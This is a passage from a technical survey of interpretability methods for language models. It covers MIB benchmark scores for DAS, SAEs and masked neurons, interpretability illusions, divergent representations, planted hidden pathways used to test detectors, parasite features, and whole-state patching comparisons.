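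MIB applies the same procedure to principal components, SAE features and the state's original coordinates, which it calls neurons. In each case the researcher uses the hypothesis only to pick features from a fixed list, so the three are on equal terms, but none is fully unsupervised in this test. The SAE features come from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, public dictionaries that other researchers had trained on general text.

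The masks have no penalty for selecting many features. A mask could select hundreds of neurons, so a good score for masked neurons doesn't show that a handful of them hold the variable.

### The scores

The table shows IIA in Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, averaged over layers. The last row is the calculated score for a swap with no effect.

| Method | Answer position | Answer letter | Carry | Continent | Country | Language |
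|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 | 94 | 54 | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| Masked neurons | 66 | 86 | 47 | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| Masked SAE features | 58 | 80 | 38 | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| Masked principal components | 53 | 65 | 37 | 62 | 48 | 53 |
| Whole state | 46 | 77 | 35 | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| No effect (calculated) | 33 | 0 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

DAS clearly separated the answer's position from its letter. In Gemma-2-2B's middle layers, it could swap the position, first at the correct option's letter and then at the final token. This fits the hypothesis that the model finds the right option and then looks up its letter.

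A swap with no effect scores 50 percent on the cities, so the scores there are less impressive than they look. For the country, SAE features and principal components did no better on average than such a swap, and DAS did only 8 points better. At its best layer, DAS reached 64 percent in Llama and 67 percent in Gemma. With every method, the country was harder to isolate than the continent or the language. One reason for the low scores is that half of the source inputs are Wikipedia sentences that mention a city without asking about it. A method can't succeed on these by copying an answer that the model was about to give, and DAS usually did worse on them than on sources that asked a question.

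These scores are not comparable with the 84.7 that HyperDAS reached on RAVEL, because that test included entities other than cities and was scored differently.

No method located the carry well. In Gemma, the averages were 29 to 33 percent, close to the 25 percent for a swap with no effect. Results were somewhat better in Llama, possibly because it reads a two-digit number as one token, while Gemma reads each digit separately. DAS seemed to work in Llama on the pairs that always change the carry, but it failed on random pairs. The benchmark's designers think it had found the tens digit of the answer instead. They suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may encode it non-linearly. Dalton's search for carries in Olmo-3-7B ended with similar uncertainty.

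For the sentences about Mary and John, MIB uses the outputs of four attention heads instead of the residual stream. It measures the squared error in predicting how strongly GPT-2 prefers the right name. DAS had errors of 2.20 for the position of the repeated name and 2.08 for its identity, compared with 2.22 and 2.35 for masked neurons. An error of 2.2 is large, because the high-level model's predictions range only from about −2.7 to 2.8.

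### Why DAS's lead is partly built in

DAS is the only one of these methods that uses the hypothesis to create its directions. A mask can only choose from existing directions. In an earlier example, the base state was (2, 1) and the source state was (0, 5), so a mask over the two coordinates can produce only (2, 1), (0, 1), (2, 5) and (0, 5). DAS swapped along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and produced (3.2, 2.6), which no such mask could produce.

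DAS also has far more numbers to adjust. In MIB, DAS used 16 directions for the answer's position. Each direction has 2,304 entries in Gemma-2-2B, so DAS adjusted about 37,000 numbers, compared with 2,304 for a mask over neurons. For the answer's letter, DAS could use half the dimensions in the state, which meant adjusting about 2.7 million numbers with only 110 training questions. The test questions were new, so DAS can't have scored well by memorising the training set. But its training loss rewards the same behaviour that the test measures, and it has more freedom to produce that behaviour.

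The MIB paper therefore calls DAS's lead unsurprising and treats DAS's scores as a target for unsupervised methods. A similar concern applies to DAS's high scores on CausalGym, an earlier benchmark of linguistic tasks. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) re-examines that benchmark.

The comparison among the masked features is fairer, and its result is more surprising. Neurons beat principal components and SAE features on most variables, though they should have no advantage if concepts lie along arbitrary directions. The designers conclude that a state's original coordinates can be useful units of analysis. However, the baselines don't include a mask over randomly rotated coordinates. Such a mask might do equally well, which would mean that neurons have no special role and the mask only needs a complete set of coordinates to choose from.

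The ranking of the masked features also depends on the task and the amount of data. Principal components did badly on the colour questions, where the designers suspect that about 100 examples were too few to compute them well. On the science questions, which test the same variables but have 2,251 training examples, masked principal components averaged 72 percent for the answer's position in Llama, compared with 74 for DAS and 55 for SAE features.

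Which method ranks first can also depend on whether scores are averaged over layers or taken from the best layer. For the answer's position in Llama's colour questions, SAE features averaged 58 percent and principal components 53 percent, but at the best layer principal components scored 74 percent and SAE features 65 percent. Chang and colleagues also searched for the best layer, in Gemma-2-2B, and masked principal components scored 0.857 there against 0.756 for SAE features.

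Small gaps on the multiple-choice task are weak evidence that one method is better than another, because MIB trained each method once and the test set has only 50 questions. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), which tests a newer method on the same variables, repeated one experiment three times at a single site in Gemma-2-2B. The scores varied by about ±0.9 points, and a single test pair accounted for 0.8 points. The paper also gives its method the same number of dimensions as DAS and includes a random subspace of that size for comparison, two controls that MIB's baselines lack.

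### What has overtaken the baselines

In 2025, the organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, invited researchers to submit new methods to MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Only one team, Lea Hirlimann and colleagues, entered the part on locating variables, submitting two extensions of DAS.

The simpler one, which the organisers call orthogonal, passes the rotated features through tanh during training. Tanh is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The other, called non-linear, passes the features through a small neural network that ends in tanh, so training can mix features in more complicated ways. The organisers say this network is used only during training, which suggests that it affects which subspace the method finds and that the final test uses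 an ordinary swap.

Both entries beat DAS on cities. Averaged over Llama's layers, the orthogonal version scored 84 percent for the continent, 70 for the country and 72 for the language, compared with 75, 58 and 63 for DAS. The non-linear version scored within a point of the orthogonal one on all three, so its small network added little. The gains were smaller on the multiple-choice questions, where the non-linear version raised the average for the answer's position from 77 to 81 percent in Llama and from 78 to 81 in Qwen. On the carry, the orthogonal version scored 53 percent and DAS 54. The team entered no results for Gemma.

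Some of the gain may come from better tuning, since MIB's designers didn't search exhaustively for the best training settings. Arad and colleagues raise the more basic concern that a flexible enough method can learn to compute a variable itself instead of finding it in the network, just as a flexible probe can memorise its labels. They call for more controls before concluding that the model uses the new features.

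Mixtures of factor analyzers describe states by region and learn their features without a hypothesis. To test them on MIB, Shafran and colleagues assigned each state to its most likely region, then trained a mask to choose among the regions and the directions within them. The table compares the methods in Llama-3.1-8B, this time at the best layer, because the researchers reported their results that way.

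| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear DAS | 89 | 78 | 79 | 94 |
| Orthogonal DAS | 89 | 79 | 79 | Not entered |
| DAS | 83 | 64 | 70 | 91 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 82 | 63 | 67 | 71 |
| Masked neurons | 80 | 59 | 64 | 73 |
| Masked principal components | 74 | 54 | 57 | 74 |
| Masked SAE features | 72 | 57 | 57 | 65 |

On cities, the mixtures came close to DAS and beat all the masked baselines. The results in Gemma were similar, except that masked neurons beat the mixtures on the country, 65 percent to 60. Shafran and colleagues also report that the mixtures beat DAS on the continent in both models, 85.7 percent to 84.2 in Gemma and 81.6 to 81.1 in Llama. But the DAS scores they used are slightly lower than the 85 and 83 in the latest version of the MIB paper. With the latest scores, the mixtures lead by less than a point in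 Gemma and trail DAS in Llama.

The mixtures did less well on the answer's position, where DAS scored about 92 percent in Gemma and the mixtures 80. In Llama, they scored below masked neurons and principal components. When the mask could choose only regions and not the directions within them, their score in Gemma fell to 39 percent, not far above the 33 percent for a swap with no effect. The same restriction made almost no difference on cities. A state's region seems to be enough to identify a city's continent, but not which of four options is correct.

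The comparison favours the mixtures in some respects. Shafran and colleagues trained new mixtures on the benchmark's own prompts, whereas the SAEs were trained on general text. They tried several numbers of regions and directions and reported the best combination. They also scored the mixtures on MIB's validation set and copied the other methods' scores from the MIB paper. The mixtures' lead of 4 to 14 points over SAE features on cities may therefore come from the training data as well as the use of regions.

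### What the ranking shows about sparse autoencoders

MIB is evidence against using public SAEs to find a variable that a researcher can already name. A shortage of training data doesn't explain their low scores, because the SAEs also scored below masked neurons on the cities task, where the masks were trained on about 30,000 examples, and on the science questions, where principal components did well.

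Part of the explanation may be that SAEs don't rebuild states perfectly. Each state is the sum of the part that the SAE rebuilds and an error. When MIB swaps SAE features, it keeps the base input's error, so even swapping every feature gives

new state = rebuilt part of the source + error of the base

Swapping SAE features can't copy information in the source's reconstruction error, whichever features are chosen, but swapping the whole state does. This could help explain why, at the best layer for the answer's position, SAE features scored 65 percent in both models, while copying the whole state scored 68 percent in Llama and 77 percent in Gemma. Another possible reason is that a dictionary trained to reconstruct activations on general text has no small set of features for something as specific as the position of the right answer.

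*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) found a similar weakness in earlier experiments, which used a simplified setting with artificial languages. The SAEs found features with recognisable meanings, but changing those features did not have the intended effects. When the researchers modified the training objective to account for causal effects, the resulting features had predictable effects. This suggests that the problem comes from what SAEs are trained to optimise and can be partly fixed, although the new objective relied on the known structure of the artificial data.

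The ranking doesn't measure how useful SAEs are for discovering variables that nobody has proposed. Every score in MIB depends on a hypothesis, which the researcher uses to train the mask and to work out the correct answer after each swap. DAS can't start without a hypothesis, but an SAE can still produce candidate features, which the researcher can try to interpret from the texts that activate them. The paper therefore questions SAEs only as a way to find *known* causal variables.

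SAEs can also help when a hypothesis is only partly right. For example, Li and colleagues used SAE features to predict which inputs their hypothesis would fit. MIB doesn't test this use, because it starts from a variable the researcher has already chosen and measures only how well a method can swap its value.

Reusing an SAE also takes less compute than repeating DAS. Once someone has trained an SAE for a layer, other researchers can use it to study any question about that layer, while DAS needs a new training run for each variable. The difference is smaller when a researcher tests a specific variable, because choosing its SAE features also requires training a mask at each site.

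## Can an intervention succeed through a pathway the model does not use?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains only on the model's answers, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) scores only the answers. A swap can therefore score well either by changing a variable the network normally uses or by pushing the state somewhere unusual and triggering a computation that plays no part in ordinary runs. Researchers have argued since 2023 about how often the second case arises and how much it matters.

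### A network with two routes to the same answer

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny example with three hidden units. The network takes in a number *x* and returns it:

first unit = *x*

second unit = 0

third unit = *x*

output = 2 × second unit + third unit

The third unit carries the number to the output. The first is causally disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant. It is 0 for every input, but any other value would change the output.

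Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so a successful swap should change the output from 1 to 5.

| What the swap copies | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The intervention in the last row swaps the value along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0). The base's value along it is 0.71 and the source's is 3.54, so the swap adds 2.83 times the direction, or (2, 2, 0), to the base. The third unit is still 1, but the second is now 2, and the output weights double it.

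A swap changes the answer only if the direction has different values on the two inputs and the later computation responds to it. The third unit meets both conditions. The mixed direction also meets both, the first through the disconnected unit and the second through the dormant one. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because a researcher who saw only the outputs would conclude that the mixed direction carries the number.

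### The same effect in GPT-2

Transformer MLPs have many disconnected directions, which are directions of neuron activity that have no effect on the MLP's output. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP expands the 768 dimensions of the residual stream to 3,072 neurons, and a matrix then converts the neurons' activity back to 768 dimensions. The matrix's null space, the set of directions it maps to zero, therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions.

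Makelov and colleagues tested whether DAS would exploit these directions on sentences such as the one about Mary and John. Earlier researchers had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the stream at the last token. Heads in layers 9 to 11 read it and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups and contributes little to the task.

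The researchers trained DAS to find one direction for the position among that MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream just after it. They then deleted part of each direction and swapped activations along what remained. For the MLP direction, they deleted the null-space part, which later computation ignores. The residual stream has no direction that every later component ignores, so for that direction they deleted the part that three of the name-copying heads don't read.

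The table shows how much each swap reduced GPT-2's preference for the right name, measured as the difference between the two names' scores. On average, GPT-2 has no preference after a 100 percent reduction and prefers the wrong name after a larger one, which is the aim of the swap.

| What the swap copied | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
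| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its null-space part, and copying the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. The stream direction kept nearly all its effect without its null-space part. It also did better than copying the whole state, which raises a separate question about learned subspaces. The stream direction was close to the direction, calculated without DAS, that most shifts the reading heads' attention between the two names. Their cosine similarity was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

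Makelov and colleagues found a stronger version of the effect in GPT2-XL, a larger model, on facts such as the Eiffel Tower's location. Swapping activations along a learned MLP direction could change "Paris" to "Rome", but the effect disappeared without the direction's null-space part, and copying the whole MLP activation had almost no effect. This may explain why other researchers had found that ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing the weights of one MLP, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35, ROME's edits closely resemble an intervention along a single direction, which also fails without its null-space part.

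"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" argues that directions that work through an unused pathway are likely to be common. If one component writes a feature into the residual stream and a later one reads it, every MLP in between receives the feature as input. The MLP's activations will probably vary with the feature along some directions that its output matrix ignores, and changing the activations along other directions will write the feature's direction back to the stream. DAS can combine these two kinds of direction even if the MLP normally has no role in the task.

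### Does a null-space component make a feature unfaithful?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), including several of the inventors of DAS, objected to the word "illusion". They pointed out that a network's activations vary in whatever directions the earlier layers produce, and there is no reason for these to be perpendicular to the directions that later weights ignore. A genuine feature can therefore have a null-space part, and deleting that part can weaken the feature.

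They demonstrated this on the three-unit network. Its output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the whole direction raises the output from 1 to 5, but swapping along the effective part alone raises it only to 1.8, which is 20 percent of the full effect. By this test, the unit that produces the entire output would also count as an illusion.

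This number depends on the length of the remaining vector. Wu and colleagues left it at its reduced length, whereas the original experiments stretched it back to length 1. Direct calculation shows that stretching removes the loss, though Wu and colleagues expected it to increase the loss. Swapping along (0, 0.89, 0.45) gives the hidden units (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. The mixed direction also passes, because its effective part lies along the same line. The three-unit network has only one output, so only one line in its hidden layer affects that output, and the stretched test can't separate the genuine direction from the mixed one. The broader argument still holds, since a null-space part alone doesn't show that a feature is spurious.

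Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP directions had an IIA between 0 and 4.2 percent, while GPT-2 gets 91.6 percent of these sentences right. Their own study of Alpaca had found scores of around 85 percent even on new kinds of input, so they took 4 percent to mean that the method had found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that accuracy is too strict a measure for a single component, because several components often contribute to the same signal. A component that removes half of the model's preference for an answer can't change the answer by itself, but three such components could. Still, a researcher who followed the usual practice of reporting IIA would not have claimed to find the position variable in this MLP. This objection is weaker against the factual-recall swaps, because they did change the model's answers.

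The MLP might also contain two real subspaces that carry the position signal and cancel each other out. Copying the whole MLP would then have no effect, while swapping one subspace would stop them from cancelling. The three-unit network can also be described this way, since rotating its hidden layer gives an equivalent network that uses the mixed direction. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out in GPT-2, but they consider it unlikely because strong signals should rarely cancel almost exactly, and because they found effective directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

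The two sides later came closer on practice. Atticus Geiger, who helped invent DAS and write the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of the illusion paper. That version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), reports that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. It also recommends intervening on the residual stream, because signals from earlier components at that token position cannot bypass a swap there.

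### Why swaps leave the natural range

The activation along a dormant direction is the same on all ordinary inputs, so any change to it creates a state the model doesn't normally produce. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) asked how often interventions create such states, which they call divergent representations.

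Even simple swaps can produce states that don't occur naturally. Suppose all the natural states for one kind of input fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. This happens because the values one coordinate can take within a disc depend on the other coordinate. Grant and colleagues prove that exhaustive swapping will eventually produce a state outside the natural region unless that region is a box whose sides line up with the coordinates.

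They also found divergence in three methods that researchers use on language models: adding the average difference between two groups of states, replacing states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and Boundless DAS. In each case, the altered states differed more from the natural states than two samples of natural states differed from each other.

Much of this divergence may be harmless. It has no effect if it lies entirely in directions that the later computation ignores. It can also be harmless when later layers use only part of the information in a variable. For example, if they respond only to whether a value is positive, replacing 2 with 9 does not change the output, even if the model never normally combines 9 with the rest of the state.

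Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a computation that is inactive on natural inputs. They give an example with two kinds of state, A and B, each a list of four numbers (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*). The network has three hidden units, each of which outputs 0 if its formula is negative:

first unit = 0.75*a* + 0.25*b* + 0.5*d* − 0.5

second unit = *b* − 0.5

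third unit = *a* + *b* − *c* − *d*

The network answers "A" if the sum of the units is positive. The natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activate the first and second units respectively. The natural B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate no units. The average difference between the groups is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which activates only the third unit. The intervention therefore makes the network answer "A", but through a unit that no natural state activates.

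A hidden pathway can also cause changes that a test misses. Grant and colleagues extended this network with a third possible answer, "C", and a context value that makes it more likely. The altered B state produces "A" when the context value is below 0.75 and "C" when it is higher, but natural states never produce "C" when the value is below 1. A researcher who tested only context values below 0.75 would miss the problem.

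Whether a divergence does harm depends on the claim. The pathway matters to someone who claims to have found the model's own mechanism, but may not matter to someone who only wants to control the model's answer. Grant and colleagues have no general way to classify a divergence as harmful, so they add a term to the DAS loss that pulls each altered state towards the average of natural states in which the variables have the intended values. In the experiments on Alpaca, a small weight on this term reduced divergence without lowering IIA. In a simulated task, a version of the term that acted only on the relevant subspaces also helped the learned alignment transfer to new classes. The term discourages harmless divergence as well as harmful divergence, and a state close to the natural ones could still activate a hidden pathway.

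### Testing detectors on planted pathways

In ordinary models, researchers can't be certain which successful swaps used the wrong mechanism, so proposed detectors are hard to check. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created a test by planting hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on all the benchmark's prompts. After each intervention, the researchers switch the pathways off. If a successful swap then loses the intended answer, they label it a wrong-mechanism success.

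The main tasks were choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and choosing "he" or "she" for a person such as a king. Some planted pathways used new units, while others drove existing neurons outside their usual range. In a harder version, the pathway kept every neuron within its usual range, and only the combination of values was unusual.

The table gives each detector's AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a random wrong-mechanism success a higher warning score than a random genuine success. Guessing scores 0.5. Each range covers the averages for the different models, tasks and types of pathway.

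| Detector | Pathways visible in individual neurons | Pathways within the normal range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the swapped state to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Grant and colleagues' test of the unnatural part of the state | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Hidden-Pathway Contribution | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Hidden-Pathway Contribution with projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

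The first detector measures how unusual the state is at the site of the swap, and often did worse than guessing. A planted pathway can change the answer after a small, ordinary-looking shift in the state, whereas a genuine success may need a larger one. The second detector adds the unnatural part of the swapped state to the states of ordinary prompts and measures how much their outputs change.

Hidden-Pathway Contribution reruns the model while forcing every MLP neuron in the layers after the swap to stay within its range on natural prompts with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. It worked well when the pathway pushed single neurons outside their range, but Liu and Chen treat this as a sanity check because they had built those pathways in nearly that way. On the harder pathways, which are a more informative test, the simple version scored between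 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. First moving the neurons' combined activity towards natural patterns improved some results but not others. On the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B, no detector was reliably better than guessing.

DAS readily found the visible pathways. When the researchers trained it on the gender task in models with these pathways, 81 to 100 percent of its successes depended on the planted pathway, even though each model had its own way to do the task. On verb agreement, the share was at most 7 percent in GPT-2 and between 47 and 76 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers then barred DAS from using the main directions of variation and the direction it had learned on the unmodified model. It still succeeded on 8 to 26 percent of the gender examples, mostly through planted pathways.

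In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut the pathways' share of successful gender interventions from nearly all to under 5 percent, while the success rate fell from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. When DAS couldn't use the genuine directions, more than 90 percent of its remaining successes still came from the pathways, even with the penalty.

These experiments show what DAS does when an easy hidden pathway exists, but not how many such pathways exist in unmodified models. In unmodified models, Hidden-Pathway Contribution flagged at most 0.8 percent of the successes of ordinary swaps. The exception was the restricted version of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B, where it flagged about 30 percent of the verb-agreement successes, or 49 of 154 in one setting. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they can't confirm them by switching off an unknown pathway. The low rates elsewhere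 support Wu and colleagues' view that such cases are rarer than critics feared, but only for visible pathways. On planted pathways, the same check caught 80 to 94 percent of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathway was visible, but at most 2.6 percent when it stayed within the normal range.

### Parasite features

A swap can also mislead by joining two directions that the model does use, but for different purposes. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a thought experiment in which a copy of a language model has one extra neuron. The neuron records whether a sentence's subject is male or female and has no outgoing connections, so the copy gives the same outputs as the original on every input. But an alignment map could read the gender from this neuron and write it onto the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping a man for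 a woman would then turn "is" into "are". IIA would support an algorithm in which gender determines the verb's number, although the model has no such rule.

Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It links a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two groups, to a steering direction, which changes the output when the state moves along it. The two directions must be causally independent in the model. Causal independence is hard to define, but the researchers say it should normally be enough that the concepts are unrelated in the training data, as with a subject's gender and a verb's number, or that moving along one direction leaves the effect of the other unchanged.

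Any invertible linear map that exchanges one new coordinate produces

new state = base + (*r* · (source − base)) *w*

where *r* is the direction that it reads and *w* the direction that it writes. A rotation has to use the same direction for both, as DAS does. A general linear map can read along the discriminative direction and write along the steering direction, and it can amplify what it reads.

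The paper's theorem gives conditions under which some invertible linear map will pass the causal abstraction test with a parasite feature:

1. There is a steering direction with a threshold on each side. Beyond one threshold the model always gives one output, and beyond the other it always gives the alternative.
2. There is a discriminative direction with a clear gap between the two groups of inputs.
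3. The two directions are not parallel.
4. States in the same group are close together along the discriminative direction, compared with their distance from the steering thresholds and the gap between the groups.

The fourth condition guarantees that a suitable amount of amplification exists. Suppose two states from different groups always differ by at least 18 along the discriminative direction, and two from the same group by at most 2. Suppose also that a push of at least 6 along the steering direction flips any state, and a push of less than 1 never flips one. If the map multiplies the difference along the discriminative direction by 0.4, swaps between groups push by at least 7.2 and swaps within a group by at most 0.8, so every swap gives the predicted output.

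A similar theorem covers rotations, but its conditions are stricter because a rotation can't amplify the gap between the groups. The gap has to be large enough by itself to push any state past the threshold, and states within each group have to be close together along both directions.

### Gender, verbs and the carry

The experiments used maps slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole state and then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates. The researchers exchanged only the first coordinate and compared this approach with an ordinary rotation.

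The first task used Pythia-1B, an open model that handles ordinary gender and number agreement well. The researchers trained the map to make sentences such as "The man next to the counter" continue with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" continue with "are". They intervened on the residual stream at the last token of the subject. On 50 new pairs, the map had strong effects in many layers, usually stronger than a rotation's. In Qwen2-1.5B, it shifted the odds towards the intended verb about 17-fold at the best layer, compared with about 8-fold for a rotation. In GPT2-medium, both shifted the odds about 12-fold, so ordinary rotations may find parasite features too, though the researchers leave this open.

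The second task, finding a carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B, was one that a researcher might take seriously. DAS with rotations couldn't reliably locate the variable, as the MIB benchmark had found. The more flexible map appeared to find it at layer 20, where swaps reliably raised or lowered the answer by 10.

Removing this subspace barely affected the model's ability to add, which also suggests that the subspace is a parasite feature. Accuracy was 98.8 percent without the subspace and 99.1 percent with it. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces gave an average of 99.12 percent. About 45 percent of sums need a carry, so if the model relied on this subspace to carry, accuracy should have fallen much further. Later layers can sometimes compensate for missing information, so the removal test isn't conclusive.

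The second result came from training the same kind of map to change the answer by other amounts when the carry changed. It succeeded at least 96.6 percent of the time for every amount from 1 to 10. With a map trained for 7, removing the carry from a sum of 91 could give 84 instead of 81, although no sensible addition algorithm has a carry worth 7. A high score for 10 is weak evidence that the model has a carry variable, because a map can score as well for 7.

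The third result comes from plots called intervention landscapes. The map reduces the relevant part of the state to two coordinates, which can be plotted. The researchers set a randomly chosen test prompt's coordinates to those of each point on the plot, let the model continue, and colour the point by how the output changed.

In the landscapes for gender and for the carry, the two groups of natural prompts were separate along one diagonal, but both lay in a region where the output didn't change. The output changed only along the other diagonal, far from any natural prompt. The control was the same plot for subject-verb number agreement, where the subject's number does determine the verb. There, the singular prompts lay in the region that produces singular verbs and the plural prompts in the region that produces plural verbs, so the same direction could both separate the prompts and change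 the output.

Success with this map is poor evidence that Llama has a carry variable, though the results don't show that it lacks one. More flexible maps are even riskier, because under mild assumptions an unrestricted non-linear map can match any network to any algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues describe the earlier illusions as a special case of parasite features. Their broader version avoids part of Wu and colleagues' objection, because the discriminative direction doesn't have to lie in a null space and the steering direction can be one that the model uses on other inputs. Parasite features are still objectionable because they connect two things the model treats as unrelated. The altered state may resemble states that the model produces for other inputs, so a check for unnatural states could miss it.

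### Checking for spurious pathways

Removing the subspace tests whether the model needs it. Researchers can compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random subspaces of the same size, as in the carry experiment. A large drop is evidence that the model uses the feature, while a small one suggests that the researcher has found a way to control the answer but not the mechanism behind it. The test can't be run on a rule that the model doesn't follow, such as the one linking gender to verb number. If the subspace is in a single component, such as an MLP, researchers can also test copying the component's whole output, although cancelling signals can hide a real feature.

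Plotting the activations from natural prompts in the subspace shows whether they already lie where the model gives the corresponding outputs. This works best with one or two coordinates, because a larger subspace is hard to plot. A researcher can also train the same kind of map on a deliberately absurd variable. If that map scores as well as the one trained on the serious hypothesis, this kind of map has too much freedom for the score to mean much.

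Checking whether activity stays within its natural range is more reliable in later layers than at the site of the intervention. Liu and Chen's results give little reason to trust a swap just because the new state is close to a natural one. Forcing later neurons back into their normal range can reveal a hidden pathway if the pathway pushes individual neurons outside that range, but this test can miss a pathway that depends on an unusual combination of ordinary values.

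**Testing on new inputs** guards against overfitting, especially when the training set has few names or sentence patterns. But an intervention can work on new examples of the same kind and still act through a pathway the model does not use. Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction worked on new names and sentence templates. Sutter and colleagues trained another parasite feature, which made a sentence's topic (food or entertainment) control whether Llama called its sentiment positive or negative, and it worked on words that were not used to train the map. A stronger test changes the context around the task. The study of price ranges in Alpaca, for example, added irrelevant sentences and changed the answer words. Grant and colleagues point out that nobody can test every context, so they recommend also reporting how far the altered states diverge from natural ones.

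## How much of a learned effect belongs to the network?

In the GPT-2 experiments on names, swapping one learned direction of the residual stream reduced the model's preference for the right name by 141 percent. Swapping the whole state, which includes that direction, reduced it by only 124 percent. Such results are common, and researchers have often taken a larger effect as a sign that a method has located a variable more precisely. Recent work attributes most of the excess to the training objective.

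### A part that does more than the whole

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared seven ways of finding a direction on 29 tasks about English grammar. In one task, the base input "The author near the senators" should continue with "is" and the source input "The authors near the senators" with "are". For each method, they replaced the base input's value along a single direction with the source input's value and measured how far this moved the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "are" to that of "is". They took the result at the most effective token position in each layer and averaged over layers.

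In Pythia-1b, DAS scored 10.74 on average, a linear probe 3.66 and the first principal component 2.07. Whole-state patching, which appears only in the appendix, scored 4.23. A typical DAS swap multiplied the odds of the source's answer over the base's by about 46,000, and a typical whole-state swap by about 69. For the median task, DAS scored two to three times as high as whole-state patching at every model size from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

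Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a similar excess. They looked for a direction that separates positive from negative feeling, using prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it." A swap scores 100 percent if it changes the model's output as much as replacing the review does. In Pythia-1.4b, a DAS direction scored 109.8 percent and a probe's direction 71.1 percent. Their code swapped the direction at every token position of a layer. Copying the whole state at every position would score exactly 100 percent, because the later layers would receive the same state as on the source input.

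### Why one part can exceed the sum

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Toygar Tanyel and Serkan Ayvaz measure learned effects against whole-state patching because it involves no training and copies only what the network computed. They express effects as multiples of the total effect, the change in log odds when the model reads the source input instead of the base. Patching the whole last state (the final layer's output at the last token) produces exactly the total effect, because the model's answer depends only on that state.

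Swapping part of a state can have a larger effect than swapping all of it. Suppose the log odds of the source's answer are *x* + 5.5*y*, where (*x*, *y*) is the state. The base state is (0, 0) and the source state is (1, 0). Swapping the value along the direction (0.6, 0.8) raises it from 0 to 0.6, which adds (0.36, 0.48) to the base and raises the log odds by 3. Swapping the whole state raises them by 1.

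| What the swap copies | Change in the state | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction (0.6, 0.8) | (0.36, 0.48) | 0.36 + 2.64 = 3 |
| Perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.64 − 2.64 = −2 |

The two parts add up to the whole, in the state and in the log odds. The first direction has a larger effect because it raises *y*, which is the same on both inputs but strongly affects the answer. The second direction's effect is −2 only because this way of splitting the change raises *y* in one part and lowers it by the same amount in the other, not because a mechanism in the network opposes the answer.

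The general result uses the difference Δ between the source and base states, and the gradient *w*, which lists how much the log odds change for a small change in each coordinate. To first order,

effect of swapping direction *d* = (*w*·*d*) × (*d*·Δ)

and the effects along any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to *w*·Δ, the effect of the whole state. A direction can therefore exceed the whole state only if the remaining directions have a negative total. In the example, "to first order" makes no difference because the log odds are a linear function of the state. In a real network, it means ignoring the curvature of the later computation.

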